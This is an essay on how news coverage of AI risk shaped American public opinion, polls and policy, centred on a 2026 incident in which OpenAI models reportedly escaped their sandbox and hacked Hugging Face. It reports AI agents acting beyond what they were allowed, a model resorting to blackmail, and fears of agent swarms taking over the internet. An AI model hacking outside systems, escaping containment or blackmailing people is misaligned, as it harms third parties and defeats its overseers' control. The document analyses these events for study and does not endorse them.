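Hobbhahn's distinction resolves most of this dispute. He and Woodward agree that the system was pursuing its assigned goal, and they differ mainly over what to call that. "Cheating" sounds less frightening than "going rogue", but it shouldn't reassure anyone much, because many warnings about advanced AI concern systems that do harm without malice while pursuing an assigned goal. Colonel Hamilton's 2023 drone story relied on the same reasoning, but the Hugging Face incident actually happened.

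In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nothing "fundamentally surprising or scary" occurred. He cites a *Financial Times* report that people had warned OpenAI its methods could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", and that its staff were unsurprised when one took place. This is good evidence that the company was careless, but weak evidence that the public has little to worry about, because a company that has an accident after being warned about it may well have another.

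### Whose fault the word implies

The other objection to "rogue" is that it moves blame from the company to the model. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, put it this way in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*: "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model." He suspected that reporters on deadline repeat whatever framing they find in a press release.

Straight Arrow agreed that national media had mostly adopted OpenAI's framing, but offered only two headlines as evidence. The word "rogue" may have come from journalists rather than OpenAI, since the statements ABC News quoted from the company's announcement use drier language, such as "unprecedented cyber incident".

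Klonick identifies three stories about who or what was at fault in the incident. They differ in the cause and remedy they suggest, as Entman's account of framing would predict. One was admiration for the models. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called it "quite mind-blowing" that they had done all this autonomously, and recommended open collaboration on safety. The campaign group ControlAI also thought the models were very capable, but concluded that countries should ban the development of superintelligent AI. Security specialists blamed OpenAI. One of them called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", which suggests that the remedy is better engineering and closer supervision.

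Readers could evidently be alarmed by the models and angry with OpenAI at the same time, and talk of rogue AI did little to protect the company, if that was its purpose. By August 7, Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, was asking whether anyone could trust OpenAI to operate responsibly, and estimated that the computing power for its investigation was worth $4 million to $15 million. Forlini also reported that many people were praising the company's candor.

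According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. By September it attributed the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning strategies that their developers did not want. This later account is closer to the safety researchers' view than to the idea that OpenAI only needed better security.

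### How agents became "civilizations"

The message of the August reports also changed as people passed it on. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely read post about them called "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations". As The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) points out, neither report mentions civilizations. Patel also speculated about the frustration the agents "felt". Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports that he named two of the agents Philip and Alexander, after the kings of Macedonia.

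In the social amplification framework's terms, Patel added symbols to a factual message, and others added more. According to Higgins, a *Time* writer called the agents' behavior "a watershed moment for human culture", and a member of Congress wrote that the agents had chosen a leader and used "kamikaze agents".

The findings themselves made some people more worried. The journalist Mathew Ingram was undecided in July about how much to worry. After the August reports, he concluded that the answer was "unequivocally yes".

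Even accurate numbers can mislead. "1,200 agents" sounds like a crowd of independent attackers, but the writer Eryk Salvaggio objected in Cybernetic Forests that it means one model running 1,200 times. He is right that the copies were much less varied than 1,200 people would be, but the attack is still just as serious, because copies of one model can divide up work and share what they find.

Nobody measured whether the talk of civilizations frightened readers, and the human-like wording that Hou and colleagues tested included no kings or conquests.

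### What persuaded the focus groups

Engagious tested messages about AI risk on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen.

The script began with current problems, including jobs, data centers and harm to children, then covered future catastrophes and ended with proposed regulations. In the July sessions, the reason it gave for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

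For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with the story of the Hugging Face incident. It reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect", that many participants were horrified, and that the new script worked with both liberals and conservatives. Catastrophes that had seemed like conjecture or scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

This is suggestive, but it is weak evidence for several reasons:

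- Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their scores.
- There was no control group. Nobody in August heard the old script, so the comparison is between different sessions held weeks apart.
- Engagious changed other parts of the script too. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. It also openly acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction.
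- The aim was to find a script that builds support for regulation. Engagious revised the one that fell short and reported that the replacement worked, which is sensible for a campaign but makes a flattering result more likely.

Engagious had planned to win the audience's trust by discussing current problems and then extend that trust to catastrophic risks. It had not expected to need a real example. Because the firm reported that its own plan fell short, its account is somewhat more believable.

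The description of the incident also came before the most striking findings. Engagious says the "full extent" of the incident emerged between its two rounds, but the outside reports appeared six days after its last session. The participants therefore reacted to a more limited account than the one in newspapers by September.

In July, participants already supported all six proposed policies, such as mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The story of the incident seems to have changed what people believed about catastrophic AI risk more than what they wanted done about it. Even in August, conservatives accepted regulation only grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

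### A real event or a better story?

One explanation for the focus group results is that a concrete event makes catastrophe seem plausible, while an authority's warning does not. Listeners have to trust Altman, who sells AI, to accept his warning, but they can judge the news that AI models broke into a company without deciding whether the models' makers are sincere. This fits AI Impacts' finding that an appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument it tested.

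The break-in showed that models could do serious things their developers didn't intend, but not that they could kill everyone or that people would be unable to stop them. People who came to believe in catastrophic AI risk after hearing about it were making a large inference, and the focus groups can't show whether it was justified.

The rival explanation is that the incident was a better story. It had an escape, a crime and a victim, whereas a list of worried executives has no plot. Engagious itself credits an "easy-to-understand narrative". Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) explains the appeal of Patel's civilizations in a similar way: "It was compelling because it was understandable."

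The participants' comments slightly support this explanation. They brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, so they may have been fitting the incident into plots they already knew. However, the August script mentioned Hollywood before they did, so the comparisons are weaker evidence.

Personal relevance, which Trippenbach and colleagues consider important, is a less likely explanation, because few Americans have any connection to Hugging Face. Hobbhahn thought OpenAI was lucky that its models had hit another AI company and not ordinary people. If the story still horrified participants, an event may not need to affect people directly to make a danger believable.

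It is also possible that conservatives objected to these particular messengers. Engagious did not test a warning from a scientist with no commercial interest in AI, so its results can't show that authority in general fails to persuade.

A short experiment could separate these explanations by giving people one of four texts: a dry report of the break-in, a gripping report of it, a dry expert warning or a gripping fictional scenario. The dry report should persuade people more than the gripping fiction if the event itself matters most, and less if storytelling does. Researchers could add a version that blames OpenAI's precautions, to test whether a story about a careless company is as persuasive as the August script, which described a model "escaping its sandbox".

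### Heavy coverage, low awareness

Most of the participants had not heard about the incident before their session. Yet Cluley wrote two days after OpenAI's admission that readers "can't have failed to hear the news headlines". Salvaggio wrote of "hundreds of breathless headlines", and Newport received more emails about the incident than about any other recent AI story he could remember.

These writers and their readers follow technology closely, so they are poor judges of what everyone else has heard. Other news also competed for attention. The lists of popular stories beside the two ABC News reports included stories about Iran, a fatal attempt to rescue a swimmer and the death of a child star, but none about the break-in. The lists come from only one website. They also included stories several days old, so a new report may not have had time to appear.

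Some participants may also have known more than they seemed to. Few people outside the industry would recognize the name "Hugging Face", and someone could have heard that an AI hacked a company without remembering which one. Engagious doesn't give the wording of its question.

Still, low awareness of the incident limits how much of a "media-driven freakout", in Higgins's phrase, the coverage could have caused, since it can't have frightened people it never reached. Like experiments that make people read an article, Engagious's sessions probably overstate the effect of the coverage. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported that by mid-September most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. But in a poll described in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), voters ranked AI last among 13 issues.

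## What polls from 2021 to 2026 show about coverage and concern

More news coverage of AI has not always come with more concern about it among Americans. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that the share of American news stories mentioning AI had grown since January 2022, and by Simon's count it was about one in ten in 2025 and the first half of 2026. Americans' concern jumped in 2023, then held level or fell for a while, depending on what pollsters asked.

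### One jump in Pew's series

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the full series of results.

| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
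| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally both | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023. Pew's Alec Tyson called it "a notable shift in public opinion" in an interview with TechNewsWorld. The 2023 survey had 11,201 respondents, too many for sampling error to explain the rise.

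OpenAI had released ChatGPT only weeks before the December survey. Over the following months, millions of people tried it, prominent researchers issued warnings, and reporters covered both. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites a study that found ChatGPT's arrival increased AI coverage and made it more negative. The timing is therefore equally consistent with news coverage raising concern and with ChatGPT itself raising it.

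Pew Research Center noted that awareness of AI had grown over the same months, but its breakdown by awareness, summarized by OODA Loop, doesn't look like a simple effect of exposure. Concern rose by 16 points, to 47%, among people who had heard a lot about AI, and by 19 points, to 58%, among those who had heard a little. The people who had heard more were less worried, but they may have started out keener on technology, and some of what they had heard would have come from colleagues rather than the news.

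After 2023 the national figure stayed between 50% and 52% for three years. From 2023 to 2026, however, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The steady national figure could mean that the news had already worried everyone it was going to worry, but it also combines these large, opposing changes.

Fear for jobs explains part of this. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But the share also rose among people aged 50 to 64, from 69% to 72%, while their overall concern fell, so fear for jobs can't be the whole explanation. Neither can a national burst of alarming news, unless it reached the younger group but not the older one.

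Pew's question concerns daily life and doesn't mention catastrophe. The 2026 survey also ended on June 28, more than three weeks before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so its results don't reflect any reaction to that news.

### Fear of extinction fell, then came back

The polling firm YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

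| Date of poll | Concerned | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 46% | 1,000 |
| November 20, 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| November 27 – December 3, 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | not given |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |

When YouGov (2023) first asked about extinction by AI, the question followed one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics said this would push people towards worry. A few days later, YouGov asked again without the earlier question, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed eight other possible causes alongside AI. The result was again 46%, so the order of the questions seems to have mattered little.

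The figure was 43% when YouGov (2023) asked again that November, and 36% a year later, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* A ten-point fall is well beyond sampling error. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who said AI does more harm than good fell similarly, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026.

These dips came while AI's share of the news was growing, which counts against the idea that the sheer amount of AI news frightens people. News about extinction in particular might still have driven the fear. YouGov's first poll came soon after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, when extinction was in the headlines, and by late 2024 the subject had become less novel. A month-by-month count of extinction stories since 2022 would test this explanation.

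The polls also give only weak evidence that the May 2025 headlines about Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail caused the rise from 37% in March to 43% in June. YouGov (2025) gives a margin of error of about four points for the June poll. If the March poll was equally precise, the margin for the change between them is nearly six points, which the six-point rise only just exceeds. Americans were also growing more pessimistic before the headlines appeared. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, and reached 47% in June.

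When YouGov asked about extinction again in 2026, the answers differed by political ideology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

The partisan gap in concern seems to be new. In June 2025, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* put concern at 50% among Republicans and 51% among Democrats. A Clearer Thinking study later that year found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. By June 2026, Pew's figures were 49% for Republicans and 56% for Democrats, so the gap had begun to open before the Hugging Face incident. By late September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)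 reported that 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious.

Liberals and conservatives lived through the same events. They may have read different accounts of them, or politicians may have influenced them, since President Trump dismissed the fears of extinction. Polls without questions about what people read can't distinguish between these explanations.

The Pew and YouGov questions measure different kinds of concern about AI. In 2023, 42% of under-30s were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 61% of people over 65. But 60% of under-30s were concerned about AI causing human extinction, compared with 30% of people over 65. A small change in wording can also change what a question is about. *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* describes a March 2026 YouGov poll in which 41% were concerned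 that "a technology" would end the human race, but that figure includes people who were thinking of nuclear weapons.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and during a series of public warnings from people inside AI companies. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll for Politico, Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports one by Ipsos, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a third. CBS News published a fourth.

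| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 13–15 | The risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk, including 17% who call it almost certain |
| CBS News, published September 18 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worry about it |
| Reuters/Ipsos, ended September 20 | AI's current effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
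| Quinnipiac, published September 30 | Future AI threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac, published September 30 | AI's effect on day-to-day life | 53% expect more harm than good |

The 39% and the 73% are compatible because the first measures what people think AI is doing now and the second measures how they feel about what it might do later. It is also easy to answer "somewhat concerned" when asked about the survival of humanity.

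Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans' general opinion of AI to see how much such differences matter. When a survey offers a middle answer, many people take it, and the share with a positive opinion shrinks. Pew and Gallup both offered one, and 9% chose the positive answer in each. Quinnipiac's question in March had no middle answer, and 34% expected more good than harm. But in all five surveys, negative opinions outnumbered positive ones.

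Four of Roser's five surveys finished before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. Whatever made Americans dislike AI had mostly done so already.

Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. One opt-in poll suggested that a fifth of adults under 30 in the United States considered the Holocaust a myth, but Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and got a figure of 3%. YouGov's panel is opt-in, so its exact percentages are somewhat suspect. Changes in its results over time are easier to trust, because a bias that is the same in every wave cancels out.

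Quinnipiac's question about daily life offers the best comparison across the summer. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after the break-in and weeks of warnings, 53% did. A security breach at a software company has little to do with most people's daily lives, so this question could easily miss a rise in fear of catastrophe. Rogue agents were in the headlines when people were asked what worried them more, but 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents acting by themselves.

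Pollsters also tend to ask about AI when it is in the news. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* opens with that week's warnings. One-off polls therefore cluster when coverage is heaviest, and few measure concern in quiet months. Annual surveys such as Pew's are less prone to this, but they could miss the effect of a story if it lasts only a week.

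### Can a three-point rise show anything?

The "new high" in Reuters' headline was a rise in the share of Americans who said AI was having a negative effect on society, from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points. Suppose the August poll was the same size. The standard error of the change, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

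$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{1277} + \frac{0.39 \times 0.61}{1277}} \approx 0.019$$

or 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 3.8 points. The true change was therefore probably somewhere between a fall of about one point and a rise of about seven.

The margin of error for a change between two polls is larger than either poll's own margin because the polls could err in opposite directions. For an observed rise of three points to be distinguishable from no change, each poll would have needed about 2,000 respondents, or more once the pollster weights the answers to match the population.

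The figure was the highest since March, which is only weak evidence that opinion was getting worse. If Ipsos had asked every month from March to September and opinion had never changed, September's result would still have been the highest of the seven about one time in seven. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which reports a separate survey in June, found 35% negative and 10% positive on a similar question. Opinion may well have been slowly worsening, but it would take several more months at 39% or above to be confident of that.

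Even if concern had definitely risen, the polls would not show why. In the Reuters poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Comparing them with the other 31% would not isolate the effect of that coverage, because people who were already uneasy about AI are more likely to follow such news.

### Thinking it likely, ranking it low

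The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. According to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters called extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and gave AI high priority. Roughly two thirds of those who gave AI high priority did not call extinction likely, and were presumably thinking of something else, such as jobs or data centers. If so, fear of catastrophe and AI's importance as a political issue could each grow without the other.

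Each voter had only two choices, so those who didn't choose AI may still care about it. Some of the 27% may also not have held the belief until the pollster raised it. YouGov noticed a similar effect in April 2023, when 43% of people were concerned about human extinction in general and 46% about extinction caused by AI. Anyone worried about the second ought to be worried about the first, so naming a cause must have prompted some of the concern. Eileen Yam, who studies public opinion at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that AI isn't at the front of most people's minds and that around a fifth answer "not sure" on some questions.

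Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks people treat the danger as theoretical because they don't see it in their own lives, and that their priorities could change fast if they did. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The Hugging Face incident, six weeks after his poll, was real but didn't affect most voters' lives. AI still came last among 13 issues in the later poll that Gold described.

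### Coverage, use, jobs and events

Before attributing a rise in concern to news coverage, researchers would have to rule out other changes from the same period. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026. Over those months, the share who had used AI to research a topic also rose, from 37% to 51%, as did the share who expected it to reduce job opportunities, from 56% to 70%. Either of these changes could have contributed to the growing pessimism, as could news coverage.

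Personal use has the least clear relationship to concern. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never did. Yet in June 2025, people who used AI at least weekly were far more positive about its effect on society than everyone else. Frequent users may be more impressed by AI and so find both its promise and its dangers easier to believe. They are also likely to be younger, and young people worried more about extinction in 2023.

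YouGov found that the share of workers worried about losing their job or hours to AI stayed at 34% or 35% from July 2023 to June 2025, while concern about extinction fell and recovered. Worry about jobs therefore can't explain that recovery. It is a more plausible explanation for what happened in the following year, when more people came to expect job losses in both Gallup's and Quinnipiac's surveys.

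News coverage may also contribute to fears about jobs. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that it would make their own jobs obsolete. People can judge their own jobs from experience, but they rely on others for information about the rest of the economy, and much of that information comes from the news.

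Events are even harder to separate from coverage because the two usually arrive together. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) describes a study in which news coverage of generative AI spiked with major breakthroughs and policy debates. The public learns about an event like the Hugging Face break-in from the news, so it makes no sense to ask how the event would have affected public opinion without coverage. A better question is whether more coverage, or more frightening coverage, would have raised concern further.

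A daily survey with a fresh sample each day could have helped answer this. The reports of August 26 revealed no new attack, but they led to a lot of new coverage, including the talk of agent "civilizations". A jump in concern that week would have come from what people learned and how they learned it. Researchers could also compare incidents of similar severity where one happened to compete with a war or an election for news coverage.

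It is also hard to isolate the effect of news coverage by comparing countries. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. Piper and Pearman found that news about AI is more negative in North America than elsewhere. Within Europe, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that people in Finland and Norway tended to associate AI with innovation and convenience, while people in Portugal and Italy were more concerned about its risks. But countries also differ in their job markets and in how much people trust institutions, and news coverage may reflect public opinion as much as shape it.

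### Do people who follow AI news worry more?

A few researchers have linked individual people's news habits to their opinions. In the 2023 survey by Yan and colleagues, Americans who followed AI news more often were more likely to worry about AI-made misinformation. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2024 study that associated using AI news with both trust and fear. If news makes some readers more hopeful and others more afraid, it could have large effects that cancel out in a national average. Another study in the review found that trust in the media and conversations with other people influenced support for AI by making people hopeful or afraid.

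In Clearer Thinking's study, a statistical model based on people's backgrounds, including age, sex and politics, accounted for only 8% of the variation in their concern about AI. The other 92% could reflect news coverage, but also temperament, personal experience and careless answers.

All these studies questioned people once, so they can't show whether the news came before the worry. Pew could find out, because its respondents belong to a standing panel that it can question again. It could record how much AI news each person follows and what they use AI for, then check a year later whether people who had started following the news had become more worried than similar people who hadn't.

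## Whether coverage moves governments, legislators and AI companies

News coverage could change AI policy without changing public opinion much, because the people who write laws and run AI companies follow the news too. National polls can't detect when a few hundred such people change their minds. The best available evidence is the order of events and the reasons decision makers gave, though both can mislead.

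### Three paths from a story to a decision

A story can persuade a decision maker directly. For example, a senator might read that AI models broke into a company, conclude that the danger is real and open an investigation.

Coverage can also influence politicians by changing what they believe voters care about. Politicians rarely have good polling on every subject, so they may take heavy coverage as a sign of public concern. This could mislead them about AI, which voters ranked last among 13 issues even after a summer of headlines.

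Finally, a story can make colleagues willing to listen to an advocate who has wanted a law for years. The story then affects when the proposal appears more than what it contains.

An official persuaded directly by the news will probably cite facts or people from it, while one thinking of voters will talk about public concern. An advocate's proposal will look much like what they wanted before the coverage. But officials can also cite a popular story to justify a decision they had already made.

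Coverage may influence what politicians say more than what they enact. In *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (2006), Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst reviewed conflicting studies of the media's power over politicians and argued that coverage is more likely to affect symbolic acts, such as speeches and parliamentary questions, than laws and budgets. Asking a question takes a legislator little effort and may bring press attention.

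### When decision makers make the news

Influence can also run from decision makers to reporters. According to the *indexing hypothesis*, reporters reflect the range of views in the debate among officials, so a policy gets critical coverage when powerful people disagree about it and little criticism when they agree. The political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed this in 1990 after studying how the *New York Times* covered American funding for rebels in Nicaragua. When opposition in Congress collapsed, opposing views faded from the paper, although most of the public was still against the funding.

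The powerful people in AI news include executives. In June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic published a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro arguing that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Quartz (2026) reports that Clark then went on CNN and compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake. Semafor reported the post as a call for a global slowdown. This coverage began with the company's own post and required no investigative reporting.

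But reporters don't always wait for executives to disclose problems. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* revealed on September 29 that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Companies have little reason to volunteer such information, so legislators may depend on reporters for it.

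### Two letters and a summit in 2023

The events that led to the first international summit on AI safety took just over seven months. Rishi Sunak was then Britain's prime minister.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late March | The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause; the British government published a plan for light regulation of AI |
| April 24 | Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind chatbots |
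| May 24 | Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| May 30 | The one-sentence statement on extinction appeared |
| June 7 | Britain announced that it would host a summit |
| November 1–2 | Governments and companies met at Bletchley Park |

Coverage of both texts came before the summit announcement. The day after the extinction statement, Sunak said that people would be concerned by reports of existential risk and that he wanted to reassure them. This is consistent with coverage influencing governments through voters' concerns. In a speech that October, he also quoted the statement itself.

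But eight days is very little time to plan an international summit, so work on it had probably begun before the statement appeared. Sunak had also heard about the danger directly from the executives at the May 24 meeting, where, according to his government, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats. All three executives then signed the statement that made the headlines, so the same few people may have done much to bring about both the coverage and the summit. ChatGPT's success and Sunak's wish for Britain to lead in technology could also explain the timing.

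The pause letter received heavy coverage too, but no government imposed a pause. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not agree to slow it down. Coverage may have helped put the danger on governments' agenda.

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) also complains that some of the least sensible voices became prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts, and made a backlash inevitable. If he is right, some of the alarm may have made later officials less receptive to warnings. This is one executive's impression, though, and he blames social media more than the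 press.

Existing counts of what legislators say and surveys of officials don't show whether coverage moved them. Stanford University's AI Index found that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings worldwide rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, but it counted every mention, not only warnings. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues found that a majority of Republican local officials came to support regulating AI between 2022 and 2023. Both changes happened while ChatGPT was spreading and news coverage was growing, so either could have caused them. A more useful study would count mentions of AI catastrophe in newspapers and in a parliament every week, and check which tends to rise first.

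### How companies responded to the break-in

OpenAI's conduct before and after the public learned of the Hugging Face incident gives only a rough idea of the effect of publicity. In early July, before any publicity, OpenAI resumed testing two days after a serious internal alert. In August, after weeks of headlines, it paused some training for two weeks. But by then its models had broken into another company, which is a much better reason to stop than an internal alert, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of publicity.

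Outside pressure may have had more effect on how much OpenAI disclosed. On July 23 its president, Greg Brockman, dodged reporters' questions about the incident. Helen Toner and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, publicly asked for details. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that OpenAI said on July 24 it would publish a technical report. The company was already conducting a review with outside advisers, so it might have published a report anyway.

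In late July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that quickly followed, including that the companies were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves.

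Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training, Anthropic for several weeks. Nolan adds that the incidents prompted the staff letter and that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. But Anthropic said it had needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

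Neither explanation mentions the press, and both companies knew what their models had done before most reporters did. But Nolan also observes that the two seemed to be competing to show more concern for safety while both prepared to sell shares to the public. Coverage may have influenced the decision to announce the pause more than the decision to pause.

The government's first response is harder to date. By July 26 there were reports that the Trump administration might create a body to judge the safety of AI models before their release. Hendrix (2026) discussed these reports with two policy researchers in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body, so the idea may owe more to him than to news coverage.

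One of the researchers, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, said people in the field had expected such an incident because government tests had already shown what the models could do. So if officials took the danger more seriously after July, new technical knowledge only partly explains why. The break-in also made a known possibility visible to people who don't read test reports.

### A resignation and a Senate investigation

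Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation from Anthropic came on September 8, as AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported. Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in a letter on September 9, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Hawley's letter is unusually clear evidence of what an official was thinking about. He wrote that "just this week" three Anthropic researchers had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The Associated Press also wrote that lawmakers appeared to be responding to the resignation (*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, ABC News, 2026).

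Still, Coxon's resignation probably didn't cause the investigation. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Hawley as acting "in light of new, disturbing evidence", and Solender and Curi trace the inquiry to the findings OpenAI had published two weeks earlier. Hawley's letter contained 16 questions and requests for a wide range of internal documents, and a senator's staff would struggle to prepare that in a day. Hawley had also questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a Senate hearing in May 2023. The resignation more likely gave him a stronger argument for an investigation he already wanted.

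It is also unclear how much the news media contributed, because Coxon published his warning on X, where Hawley or his staff could have read it before any newspaper reported it.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, fits the pattern of an existing advocate who gets an opportunity to act. He had called for AI safeguards before, and Altman had met him in June. In the week of the resignation, he announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, cited the break-in when he made a narrower request, that OpenAI give federal cybersecurity agencies information they could use to assess its models.

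Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30 titled "Rogue AI", though many experts disliked the word "rogue". Kate Klonick had feared that such language would distract legislators from liability, but Hawley still demanded liability: "if you break it, you pay for it." Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Altman declined to appear and that senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead.

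Most of these responses were symbolic, as Walgrave and Van Aelst would expect. The Associated Press noted that Congress had long been reluctant to regulate technology and had done little with a bipartisan 2024 report that recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

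### Executives call for slower development

On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He said two things had convinced him over the preceding months. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

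The incident had been in the news for weeks by then, but Amodei cited METR's investigation to support his description of it, and he didn't need news coverage to know how fast his own company's models were improving. Anthropic had already said in June that it would be good to have the option of slowing down, so the incident and its coverage can't have created that position. They may have hardened it, since Amodei's wording in September was "we must".

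The essay then became news itself. Trent (2026) says in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis agreed within hours and that lawmakers hurried to comment. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the call was gaining support. In a later Reuters/Ipsos poll, most Americans said they had followed news of these calls. In this case, influence seems to have run mainly from executives to the press and then to the public.

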